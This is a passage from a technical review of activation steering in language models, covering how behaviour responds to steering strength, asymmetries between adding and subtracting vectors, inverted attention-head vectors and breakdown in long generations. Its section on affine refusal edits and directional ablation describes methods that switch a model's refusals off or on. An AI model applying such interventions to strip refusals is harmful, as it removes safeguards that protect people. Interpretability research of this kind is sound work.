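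The straight part of the curve matters because researchers often summarize the whole response with one slope. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, the steerability score is the slope of the least-squares line fitted to average logit differences at several steering strengths.

### Where the line ends

In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the trait-matching answer followed an S-shaped curve as α changed, and its log-odds changed linearly with α. This held for α between −3 and 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two traits. Between −1 and 1, the probability also changed almost linearly.

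Bigelow and colleagues focused on the range of strengths where the response kept moving in one direction. Their fits used 29 of the 33 strengths, the number that would remain after excluding ±5 and ±10. The linearity they report therefore applies to a range they chose partly because the response was well behaved there.

At larger strengths the average probability returned to 0.5, even after very long runs of examples that would otherwise have pushed it close to 1. If very strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived, the model gives the same probability of Yes to every question. Yes matches the trait on half of the questions, so the average is 0.5 whether the model always favors Yes, always favors No or has no preference. This explanation is consistent with the examples in the prompt no longer having an effect.

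Steering toward narcissism broke down at larger strengths than steering toward the other traits, but it also had less effect at small strengths. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism examples and vector may carry a weaker signal. A shorter steering vector would also produce both results, because the same α would then be a smaller relative dose.

The team found no clear effect of steering in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. In the models that did respond, steering had a clear effect only at one layer or a few neighboring layers. A linear response with a useful slope therefore occurs only for particular combinations of model, layer and behavior, which researchers have to find by testing.

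### Separating preference from usable output

The log-odds between two answers don't show whether the model would still give either of them. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate two quantities from the same pair of answers. One answer expresses the concept and the other its opposite, such as a glowing and a scathing review of the same restaurant. The model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, respectively.

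Preference is the leaning toward the concept:

preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

Utility is meant to capture whether the model still produces a valid answer of either kind:

utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 0.792 and 0.108, which give preference log-odds of 2.0 and utility log-odds of 2.2. If strong steering then cuts the probabilities to 0.0088 and 0.0012, the preference log-odds stay at 2.0 but the utility log-odds fall to −4.6, so only the utility log-odds reflect the damage.

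This works well for Yes-or-No questions, where P₊ + P₋ is the chance that the model answers in the requested format. It is less convincing for open-ended text such as restaurant reviews, because the formula counts only two of the many good reviews a model could write. A model that would write a different but excellent review gets a low score. Long answers also have tiny probabilities. A 50-token review has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ if each token has a probability of 0.5.

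Xu and colleagues allow for this by optionally averaging the loss over the tokens of each answer. The results are then no longer probabilities of whole answers, and the formula can fail. If two answers each have an average token probability of 0.6, the sum is 1.2, and the formula takes the logarithm of a negative ratio, which is undefined. Their utility score is best understood as a measure of how likely two reference texts still are under the steered model.

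### Three regions of preference

Xu and colleagues measured both scores in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 14, the same layers that Bigelow and colleagues had used. They worked with three datasets:

- Psychopathy, a set of personality questions, with 500 items for training and 100 for testing.
- PowerSeeking, a set of open-ended prompts, with 500 items for training and 200 for testing.
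- Ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for comparing steering methods, with 64 training items and 8 test items for each concept.

They compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors they trained by gradient descent. They also scaled two kinds of change to the model's weights: a direct update to one weight matrix, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small added matrix.

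As the steering strength α moved away from zero in either direction, preference typically changed almost linearly at first, then bent in a transitional region, and finally flattened. Utility was highest near α = 0, declined as the strength grew, and eventually leveled off. The curves looked similar for steering vectors and scaled weight changes, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on the method used to shift the activations.

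In some cases, a little steering in one direction raised utility slightly above its unsteered value, which can happen when a model is not perfectly trained.

### The activation-manifold account

To explain the bend, Xu and colleagues assume that ordinary inputs produce activations on or near a low-dimensional region of activation space, the activation manifold. A small push along the steering vector leaves the activations close enough to the manifold for the later layers to handle, but a large push moves them so far away that those layers decode them unreliably.

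They describe the loss of reliability with a validity factor D, a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the state moves away from the manifold. With their slope renamed s, the preference log-odds are

preference log-odds = (s·α + β)·D(α) + b

The slope s measures how well the steering vector lines up with the direction that the model uses for the preference. The constant β is how far the unsteered state already lies along that direction, and b is an offset that steering doesn't change. For utility, they assume that the steering vector is at right angles to whatever direction carries general competence. The slope term then drops out and only the decay remains:

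utility log-odds = β_u·D_u(α) + b_u

For positive strengths, the validity factor has the form

D(α) = [1 + (α − m)² / L]^(−p)

where m is the strength at which the steered state lies closest to the manifold, L sets how far the state can move before D falls noticeably, and p sets how steeply D falls after that. Negative strengths have their own m, L and p, because models often respond unequally to pushes in opposite directions. If m is not zero, D peaks at a small nonzero strength, which lets the formula reproduce the cases where a little steering raised utility.

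### What the formula can produce

Let s = 1, β = 0 and b = 0, and let D = 1/(1 + α²/25), which corresponds to m = 0, L = 25 and p = 1. The log-odds are then α/(1 + α²/25). At α = 1 they are 0.96, close to the 1.0 that a linear response would give. They peak at 2.5 when α = 5, then fall to 2.0 at α = 10 and 1.2 at α = 20. Past the peak, stronger steering weakens the preference because D falls faster than α grows.

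The other columns of this table change one setting at a time:

| α | p = 1, β = 0 | p = 0.5, β = 0 | p = 1, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 0.25 |

With p = 0.5, D eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/α, so αD approaches a constant and the log-odds climb to a plateau at 5. Only p = 0.5 gives an exact plateau above the offset b. With a larger p the log-odds eventually fall back to b, and with a smaller p they keep rising without limit. Over a limited range of strengths, though, a value of p near 0.5 would look just as flat.

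With β = 2, the model already favors the concept before any steering, with a probability of 0.88. Steering first raises the log-odds from 2.0 to about 3.7, near α = 3.4, but by α = 20 they have dropped to 1.3, below the unsteered value. This happens because D shrinks the contribution of β along with that of the steering vector. When β is positive and D falls far enough, strong steering leaves the model with a weaker preference for the concept than it had without steering.

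### What the good fits establish

Xu and colleagues measure how well their curves fit using R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. A perfect fit scores 1, and a horizontal line at the average scores 0. Most values were above 0.95. For difference-of-means vectors, the preference fits averaged 0.98 in Gemma and 0.97 in Qwen over the three datasets, and the utility fits averaged 0.98 in both models. The lowest value on the training data was 0.83, for one LoRA variant on psychopathy. When they fitted new curves to the test items, the results were similar, with a low of 0.70 for another LoRA variant.

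It was harder to predict the test items with a curve fitted to the training items. For difference-of-means vectors in Gemma, preference R² was 0.99 on PowerSeeking, 0.75 on AxBench, and −0.14 on psychopathy, which is worse than always guessing the average. In Qwen, all three values were between 0.80 and 0.94. Some of the scaled weight changes did far worse, and one reached −12 on AxBench. Xu and colleagues conclude that the curves generalize well overall, particularly for vectors. That seems fair for utility in most settings, but for preference the parameters clearly depend on the questions asked.

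The preference formula also has nine adjustable parameters for one curve: s, β, b, and three more for each sign of α. As the table shows, it can produce a hump, a plateau or a decline below the starting value, and with a large enough L it gives a straight line. A formula this flexible will match most smooth curves. A high R² therefore confirms that the response is smooth and has one of these shapes, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

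Normalization can produce the same formula without any manifold. Suppose steering happens just before the final normalization, which divides the stream by its length. The logit difference between two answers is then proportional to (s·α + β) divided by the length of h + αv. If v is at right angles to h, that length is proportional to √(1 + α²/L), where √L is the strength at which the added vector becomes as long as the stream. This is Xu's formula with p = 0.5. Otherwise, the only change is that m is nonzero. In a real model, the layers between the steering point and the final normalization complicate this, so normalization may not fully explain the bend. But because both explanations can produce the same formula, a good fit is not enough to distinguish them.

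Xu and colleagues infer D from the output curves rather than calculating it from the activations. A stricter test would measure how far each steered state lies from the states that ordinary text produces, and check whether D falls with that distance. Another would require preference and utility to share one D, since both are supposed to degrade as the steered state leaves the same region. The published fits allow a separate D for each.

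Results from generated text also call for caution, because several curves can fit the same data about equally well and some conclusions depend on which one the analyst picks. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, varied steering strength for models in ordinary chat and in agent settings, where they use tools over several turns, and fitted a four-parameter S-shaped curve chosen in advance. This curve scored better than its alternatives in only one of five cases on a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The estimated shift in the curve's midpoint between chat and agent settings differed by up to a factor of three depending on the form of the curve, although its direction was much more stable.

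A curve can also fit well when steering has only a small effect. On psychopathy, the difference-of-means vector raised Gemma's accuracy from 50 to 53 percent and Qwen's from 50 to 55 percent, although the fitted curves had R² values of 0.97 and 0.98. The answer changes only when preference crosses zero, and preference can rise smoothly from a low starting level without reaching zero.

Separating preference from utility has proved useful for training steering vectors. Xu and colleagues trained vectors with a method called SPLIT, which rewards a gap between the two answers while keeping both probable. On a combined AxBench score for concept, instruction-following and fluency, with a maximum of 2, SPLIT reached 1.65 in Gemma, compared with 1.56 for a rival training method and 1.06 for the plain difference of means. SPLIT's objective contains no term for distance from the manifold, so these gains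 are not evidence for or against the manifold account.

### Predicting the effect of other directions

If the linear region works as described, it should be possible to predict how strongly a new direction will steer by measuring how well it aligns with one known to work. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with 14 directions for each concept. These ranged from the difference of means to a direction close to the best probe, which is the direction that best detects whether the concept is present. The probe differs from the difference of means because it discounts directions along which examples of the same kind vary widely.

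Researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B toward truthfulness and positive sentiment. For truthfulness, they measured the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the log-odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at an equal side effect. They defined the side effect as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when steering changes nothing. This is a better basis than an equal relative dose η, because in their results models responded differently to the same η. A relative dose of 0.1 was suitable for Llama and Qwen, but its side effect was about 100 times larger in Gemma, so they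 used 0.01 there.

Their first-order rule assumes that only the part of the push that points along the difference of means affects the behavior:

effect of direction w ÷ effect of the difference of means ≈ (strength allowed for w ÷ strength allowed for the difference of means) × cosine

The allowed strength for each direction is the strength at which it reaches the common side-effect limit. The cosine measures how closely the two directions align, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for directions at right angles. If a direction has a cosine of 0.3 and the side-effect limit allows 1.4 times the usual strength, the rule predicts 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 times the effect of the difference of means.

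The table gives predicted and measured effects at three points along the family, as multiples of the effect of the difference of means. The parameter λ, in units of the average variance τ, sets the position in the family. The best probes lie near λ = τ, and larger values of λ give directions closer to the difference of means. The last column gives the correlation r between the predicted and measured effects of all 14 directions.

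| Concept and model | Predicted, τ | Predicted, 10τ | Predicted, 100τ | Measured, τ | Measured, 10τ | Measured, 100τ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.97 |
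| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The rule ranks directions well and located the group of strongest directions in all six cases. For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, its predictions at 10τ and 100τ are almost exact. Near the best probe, it overestimates the effect in both models, by nearly a factor of two in Llama. A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted sizes are right, because correlation ignores a constant factor. For truthfulness in Gemma, the predictions are only about half of the measured effects, yet r is 0.91. The 14 directions also lie along one smooth path, so they provide far fewer than 14 independent tests.

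Sadeghi and Becker attribute the errors to factors the rule leaves out. For sentiment, intermediate directions steered Llama and Qwen more strongly than predicted, so the part of the steering vector at right angles to the difference of means must have helped. In Gemma, the difference of means contains a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers toward it, which lowers every other direction's cosine with the difference of means. In terms of Xu's formula, the slope s depends on alignment with the direction that the later layers use, which the difference of means only estimates.

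Part of the sentiment error may arise because Sadeghi and Becker built the sentiment directions from long extracts of reviews but steered on short ones followed by a fixed phrase. When they used the same texts for both, the advantage of intermediate directions over the difference of means disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

The test also covers only weak steering. The common side effect was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, a very small change in the model's predictions, and the largest strengths in the sweep produced at least 27 times as much. Sadeghi and Becker later compared the directions again at side effects from a quarter of the original level to four times that level, which is roughly half to double the original strength because the side effect grows with the square of the strength. The strongest direction remained far from the best probe across this range, but they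 did not repeat the comparison of predicted and measured effects at strengths where the response is no longer linear.

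## Experiments that both add and subtract a vector

If steering were perfectly symmetrical, subtracting a vector would do the exact opposite of adding it. Researchers who sweep α through negative and positive values rarely see this. They find several kinds of asymmetry, which are easy to confuse:

- **Unequal effects:** adding the vector strengthens the behavior and subtracting it weakens the behavior, but by different amounts.
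- **Wrong sign:** adding the vector weakens the behavior even at low strength, either on some prompts or on average over all of them.
- **Reversal:** the vector works as intended at low strength and has the opposite effect at high strength.

Adding and subtracting a vector can have unequal effects even when nothing is wrong with the vector. If adding a vector shifts behavior in the wrong direction on average, reversing its sign can make it useful.

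### How the starting point makes effects unequal

Suppose an unsteered model gives the answer that shows a behavior with probability 0.90, a log-odds of 2.20, and a vector shifts the log-odds by exactly 2 in either direction. Adding the vector raises the probability to 0.985, and subtracting it lowers the probability to 0.55. The loss of 35 percentage points is about four times the gain of 8.5, even though the two shifts in log-odds are equal. From a starting probability of 0.10, adding has the larger effect, raising the probability to 0.45, while subtracting lowers it to 0.015. A finding that a behavior is "easier to suppress than to promote" may therefore only mean that the unsteered model already shows it most of the time.

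Converting to log-odds removes this effect for a single prompt, but doesn't fully remove it from averages. In the corrigibility results of Panickssery and colleagues, adding the vector at α = 1 moved the log-odds of the average probability by 1.30, while subtracting it moved them by 0.48. This looks like a real difference between the two directions, because the unsteered probability of 0.57 is close to the middle of the scale.

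Adding a vector can change the average probability more than subtracting it does, even when both shift the log-odds by the same amount. If half of the questions start at a probability of 0.999 and the other half at 0.10, and the vector shifts every question's log-odds by 3, the average rises from 0.55 to 0.85 when the vector is added but falls only to 0.49 when it is subtracted. Questions at 0.10 have much more room to rise than to fall, while those at 0.999 are on the flat part of the logistic curve, where a shift of 3 hardly changes the probability. To tell whether a vector's effect is really asymmetrical, one needs each prompt's log-odds with the vector added and with it subtracted.

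### Unequal effects inside the network

Even for a single prompt, adding and subtracting the same vector can shift the log-odds by different amounts, partly because later layers normalize the residual stream. For example, if a stream of length 10 has a component of 3 along the steering direction, its normalized component is 0.30. Adding 4 units gives a component of 7 in a stream of length 11.8, or 0.59. Subtracting 4 gives −1 in a stream of length 9.6, or −0.10. The normalized component moves by 0.29 when adding and 0.40 when subtracting, because adding lengthens the stream and subtracting shortens it. This is one reason Xu and colleagues fitted separate parameters to positive and negative strengths.

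Another cause is that plain addition ignores how much of the behavior is already present. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose make this argument about refusal in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant matters because it fixes where zero is. Let r⁺ be the average activation on examples that show refusal, r⁻ the average on examples that don't, and r = r⁺ − r⁻ the steering vector. The refusal level of an activation h is then

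level(h) = (h − r⁻)·r / |r|²

This is 0 for the average activation without refusal and 1 for the average activation with it. Plain addition changes the level from its current value to that value plus α. Marshall and colleagues instead remove whatever component h has along r, put back the component that r⁻ has, and then add αr:

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(r⁻) + αr

where proj is the projection onto r. The level after this edit is α, whatever it was before. Consider a typical harmless prompt, which the model answers, and a typical harmful one, which it refuses:

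| Intervention | Level, harmless prompt | Level, harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Plain addition, α = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain addition, α = −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the vector changes how the model responds to the harmless prompt, and subtracting it changes how the model responds to the harmful one. Adding it to the harmful prompt (level 2) or subtracting it from the harmless prompt (level −1) pushes the activation past the average of the group it already belongs to. The behavior has little room to change there, and the activation may lie outside the region that later layers handle well.

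Up to that point, the affine argument applies the reasoning of the 0.90 example to activations. If the log-odds of refusing rose in a straight line with the level, plain addition would shift them equally in both directions on every prompt. The argument can therefore explain unequal shifts in log-odds only if the relationship bends beyond the two averages. Even so, the affine edit makes a correction that a change of scale cannot, because it brings both prompts to the same level.

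Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten models, with Llama 3 70B judging whether each reply was a refusal. Without steering, Llama 3 8B gave career advice and declined to help with a network of hijacked computers. With plain addition at α = 1, it refused both. With the affine edit, it answered both at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1. Over many prompts, the affine edit controlled refusal better than plain addition did, but imperfectly. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts nearly coincided at α = −0.5 and 1.5, rather than at 0 and 1, where the derivation implies they should. A more thorough method of erasing the concept did not help and often made the results worse.

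The choice of zero point also affects whether the output stays readable. An older method, directional ablation, removes the component along r and adds nothing back, which treats the origin of activation space as the point where refusal is absent. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, ablation turned the replies into strings of digits and word fragments, while the affine edit gave readable text. All of this evidence concerns refusal, and prompts for other behaviors may not separate as clearly into two groups.

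### One slope for both directions

The most common summary of a two-sided sweep comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21 on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them written by a language model to test for a single trait or belief. They built difference-of-means vectors from 40 percent of each dataset, used 10 percent to choose the layer, and tested on the rest. For each question, they recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer, with α ranging from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5.

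Tan and colleagues defined steerability as the slope of the least-squares line through these points. Because the strengths are symmetrical around zero, the slope has a simple form:

steerability = Σ α·y(α) / Σ α² = Σ α·y(α) / 7

where y(α) is the logit difference at strength α. A slope of 1 means that each unit of α adds about 1 to the log-odds.

The slope cannot show whether the two directions are equally effective. These three made-up responses, given as changes from the unsteered logit difference, all have a slope of exactly 1:

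| α | Equal in both directions | Only adding works | Falls back at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

If a response rises by the same amount whether the vector is added or subtracted, the two changes cancel in the overall slope. Checking whether subtraction works therefore requires the separate slopes on each side of zero, or the curve itself. Tan and colleagues recomputed steerability over other ranges of strength and found the same overall trends. That supports their comparison of behaviors, but it doesn't show that the individual curves are straight.

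The slope of an average also hides differences between prompts. If half of the prompts have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average response has a slope of 1, the same as if every prompt had a slope of 1.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

When Tan and colleagues fitted a slope to each question separately, the slopes varied widely within every dataset. Some were negative, meaning that adding the vector made the intended answer less likely. Tan and colleagues called these questions anti-steerable, and they made up almost half of several datasets. The slopes for one type of corrigibility clustered around a single positive value, while those for myopic reward, a preference for small immediate rewards, formed two separate clusters.

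Part of the explanation is a bias toward particular answer labels. Suppose each unit of α adds 1 to the log-odds of the behavior and also adds 1.5 to the log-odds of answer B over answer A. The slope is then 2.5 on questions where B shows the behavior and −0.5 on questions where A shows it. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average slope is 1, even though adding the vector makes the behavior less likely on half of the questions.

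Tan and colleagues found this kind of bias for A against B and for Yes against No, even though they had balanced the labels in the data used to build the vectors. The preferred label varied by dataset: the model was easier to steer toward B on a dataset about one type of corrigibility, and toward A on a dataset about self-awareness. The usual correction for label bias adjusts the unsteered logits, which does not help here because the bias is in how far steering moves them. The labels explained much of the variation in steering's effect between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

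Behaviors that steered well in Llama also tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so how hard a behavior is to steer seems to depend largely on the behavior itself or its dataset. A second search over layers for the worst datasets found the same best layer for almost all of them, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the weakest results.

The researchers built vectors under one prompt and applied them under others, such as one telling the model that it believed humans were, or were not, watching it. The vectors tended to work less well the more the new prompt had changed the unsteered answers, although the correlation was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This dependence on context would follow from the affine argument, but also from many others.

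Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, followed up using 36 of these datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering shifted the model's behavior the wrong way on about one third of the inputs, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

Tan and colleagues count an input as anti-steerable if its slope over the whole grid is negative, while Braun and colleagues do so if its logit difference is lower at α = 1 than without steering. For example, if a question has a logit difference of −3 at α = −1, 0 at α = 0 and −0.2 at α = 1, its slope is positive, but Braun's rule counts it as anti-steerable because the value fell from 0 to −0.2 when the vector was added. The share of anti-steerable inputs also doesn't reflect the size of the effect, since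 a fall of 0.01 counts as much as a fall of 3. Shares from the two studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses the grid from −1.5 to 1.5 only to rank the datasets by their average slope. It measures the effect on individual inputs at α = 1, where 29 to 43 percent of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt used to build the vector. Among the six most steerable datasets, the share was still 9.5 to 22.5 percent, although the average logit difference rose by 2.1 to 3.2. Among the six least steerable, the share was around half, and the average effect was negative for some kinds of prompt.

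Better prompts for building the vector did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt that combined instructions, worked examples and pre-filled answers in different ways. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. They all worked well on much the same datasets, but the individual questions that moved furthest often differed between vectors, and for some pairs of vectors the rankings of questions were negatively correlated. An input that resists one vector for a behavior may therefore respond to another, so anti-steerability depends on both the input and the vector.

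### Predicting which vectors will work

A steering vector is the average of the differences between paired activations, so Braun checked how well those differences agree by measuring the cosine between each one and the vector. Datasets with higher average cosines had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. A second predictor was separability, which is how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the steering direction relative to their spread. Steering was weak and unreliable where the two groups overlapped heavily.

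The steering vector is also shorter when the differences it averages disagree. Two differences of length 10 that point 120 degrees apart average to a vector of length 5. In the thesis, an individual difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. A given α multiplies a shorter vector in the least steerable datasets, so it gives a smaller relative dose η. This partly explains their low steerability, because the slope measures change per unit of α, not per unit of added length. But a small dose can't explain why steering moves some inputs the wrong way, since if the response is roughly linear, a longer vector would only move them further in that direction.

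In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the test to six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and to 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor of Tan's slope was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Its correlation with the slope was 0.76 across all models and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model. The average cosine did almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

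The first of these correlations is partly built in, because the vector's length appears in the ratio and also affects the slope. Controlling for the dataset or the layer left it at 0.74, but neither control removes the effect of length. In a simulation where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew a feature's true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means had recovered that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This supports the idea that steering fails when the vector points the wrong way, but neither they nor Braun claim to have shown a cause. Their tests also rely on answers to two-option questions and on a single slope for both signs, so they can't distinguish between a vector that fails only when it is subtracted and one that is mediocre in both directions.

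### Vectors that work backwards

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that detect a concept very well but suppress it when added. They steered the output of one attention head at a time instead of the whole residual stream. Attention heads are the parallel units within each attention step.

They tested corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness in Olmo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B, a total of 15 model-concept pairs. For each pair, they kept only heads whose difference-of-means vector separated examples with and without the concept. They measured separation as the probability that a random positive example scores higher along the vector than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They generally required at least 0.85, or 0.80 for truthfulness. They then steered each head at more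 than 40 strengths between −200 and 200 and discarded strengths that damaged the output.

For every pair, they found at least three heads whose vectors worked backwards. They selected three of these inverted vectors and three regular ones per pair for closer study, 45 of each in total. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen separated the examples with a score of 0.97. Yet the probability of the wealth-seeking answer fell steadily as α rose, and its highest value under subtraction was 0.5 above its lowest value under addition.

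An inverted vector shifts behavior in the wrong direction on average over all questions, at least across most of its usable strengths. Swapping addition and subtraction corrects this. If only some inputs are anti-steerable, meaning they move in the wrong direction, the swap helps those inputs but harms the rest.

Finding inverted vectors by sweeping every head is expensive, especially in free text, so Torop and colleagues looked for a sign of inversion inside the network. Adding a head's own concept vector to its output always makes that output look as if the concept were present. The question is how heads in later layers react. The procedure is as follows:

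1. Take a later head that also detects the concept well, and record the dot product of its output with its own concept vector. A higher value means that the concept looks more present there.
2. Steer the earlier head at several strengths and measure how much the average dot product changes, in units of its standard deviation over the unsteered questions.
3. Fit the slope of this change against α, and average the slopes over all later heads that detect the concept well.

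They call the result the spoof score. If a later head's dot product falls by 0.6 standard deviations at α = 10 and rises by 0.6 at α = −10, its slope is −0.06. A negative average means that steering one head toward the concept makes later heads look as if the concept were absent.

Among 45 regular and 45 inverted vectors, a random regular vector had a 0.91 probability of scoring higher than a random inverted one. Calling every vector with a negative score inverted was right 81 percent of the time. The researchers took these measurements at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything, so the score doesn't depend on the quality of the output. They describe it as a way to diagnose inversion and don't claim that it explains the cause. Since they had picked the clearest examples of both kinds, the accuracy may be lower for ordinary heads.

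Inference-time intervention, an older method, selects the heads that best detect a concept and steers them all with the same sign. If some of those heads are inverted, steering them pushes the output away from the intended effect. Torop and colleagues flipped the sign for every selected head with a negative spoof score and compared the results in free text, both for promoting and for suppressing each concept. Flipping improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 percent. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

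In Gemma, for example, the unsteered model scored 0.71 for truthfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. With the original method, trying to promote truthfulness left the score at 0.71, and trying to suppress it raised the score to 0.75. With the flipped signs, promotion gave 0.82 and suppression gave 0.65. The heads could steer truthfulness, but some needed the opposite sign, so the original scores alone could wrongly suggest that the model can't be steered toward truthfulness or that the concept has no usable direction.

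These results limit how much we can rely on the geometric predictors. Braun's separability predicts the average slope for vectors in the residual stream, but the inverted vectors belong to single heads, where separation can be almost perfect even when the effect is negative. The study doesn't show how common inverted heads are, since the team stopped at three per pair. Still, the gains from flipping suggest they are common enough to matter among the heads people would normally choose.

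### Does the effect reverse at high strength?

A vector could also have the intended effect at low strength and the opposite effect at high strength. The clearest sweep of this kind is by Bigelow and colleagues, in which strong steering brought the average probability of the trait-matching answer back to 0.5. After a long run of examples, the unsteered model gives that answer almost every time, so adding enough of the vector lowers the probability. With no examples, the probability starts near zero, so subtracting enough of the vector would raise it toward 0.5.

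This is probably not a real reversal. A model that no longer responds to the question also scores 0.5, and the curve crosses its starting value only because 0.5 is on the other side. The same caution applies to the formula of Xu and colleagues. Its value can end below where it was without steering, but by then the two answers it compares may have become very unlikely.

Free-text results can mislead in similar ways because they depend on how the judge scores broken replies. Suppose that unsteered replies average 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 4, and that strong steering gives every readable reply a 4. If the judge scores broken replies as 1, the average is 2.8 when 40 percent are broken and 1.9 when 70 percent are broken. The drop below 2.0 looks like a reversal of the steering effect. A judge that looks only for words linked to the concept could give the same replies high scores, including the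 broken ones. Hallucination scores in free text have also risen both when the vector was added and when it was subtracted, which a linear relationship between steering strength and score could not produce.

Torop and colleagues scored every broken reply against the intended effect, as 1 when they were promoting a concept and as 4 when they were suppressing it. This rule prevents nonsense from counting as success, but at high strength it would make the steering effect appear to reverse. To avoid this, they discarded any strength at which more than 5 percent of replies were broken. Since a broken reply can lose at most 3 points, the scoring rule can then change an average by no more than 0.15. In two-option questions, they discarded strengths that produced more invalid answers than the unsteered model, or at which more than 80 percent of the answers were the same option. The 80 percent limit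 would catch a model that kept choosing the same option, as in the sweep by Bigelow and colleagues.

One kind of reversal can happen while the output is still coherent. In the four-token example from the simplified model, token B is less likely at α = 3 than without steering, although the concept it belongs to has become almost certain. An experimenter who tracked only B could wrongly conclude that strong steering had made the concept less likely.

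A convincing reversal of a whole behavior would need answers that are still valid, still change with the question, and show the same pattern under a second scorer. Neither Tan's nor Braun's results include such a case, but their sweeps end at α = 1.5 and are summarized as slopes or as single effects at α = 1. Torop's team removed the strengths at which the output degrades before looking at the curves. These experiments therefore either didn't reach or deliberately left out the high strengths where a reversal would be most likely.

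## Generated text at high strength and how it breaks down

Most of the measurements so far come from a single next token. In a longer reply, the model also reads everything it has already written under steering, so its mistakes can lead to more mistakes.

Suppose that steering gives each token a 1 percent chance of being a serious mistake. A one-token test would find no mistake 99 percent of the time, but only 37 percent of 100-token replies and 5 percent of 300-token replies would be free of mistakes. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely. Raj found that settings chosen to keep benchmark losses small transferred unevenly to free-form text.

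In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for "sharp" directions, along which a tiny change in the steering vector causes a large change in the model's behavior at the first generated token. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the 15 sharpest directions accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of the squared length of a difference-of-means vector. Removing this part shortened the vector by less than 3 percent and left its cosine with the original above 0.974.

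At the first token, the cleaned and original vectors performed almost identically. In replies of 80 to 150 tokens, the cleaned vector did better in all 25 conditions tested. The difference could come from compounding errors, where one mistake leads to the next. The sharp part could also simply have more effect at later positions, where the context is different, than at the first token. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but the one-token score missed most of the difference in either case.

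### Loops and early endings

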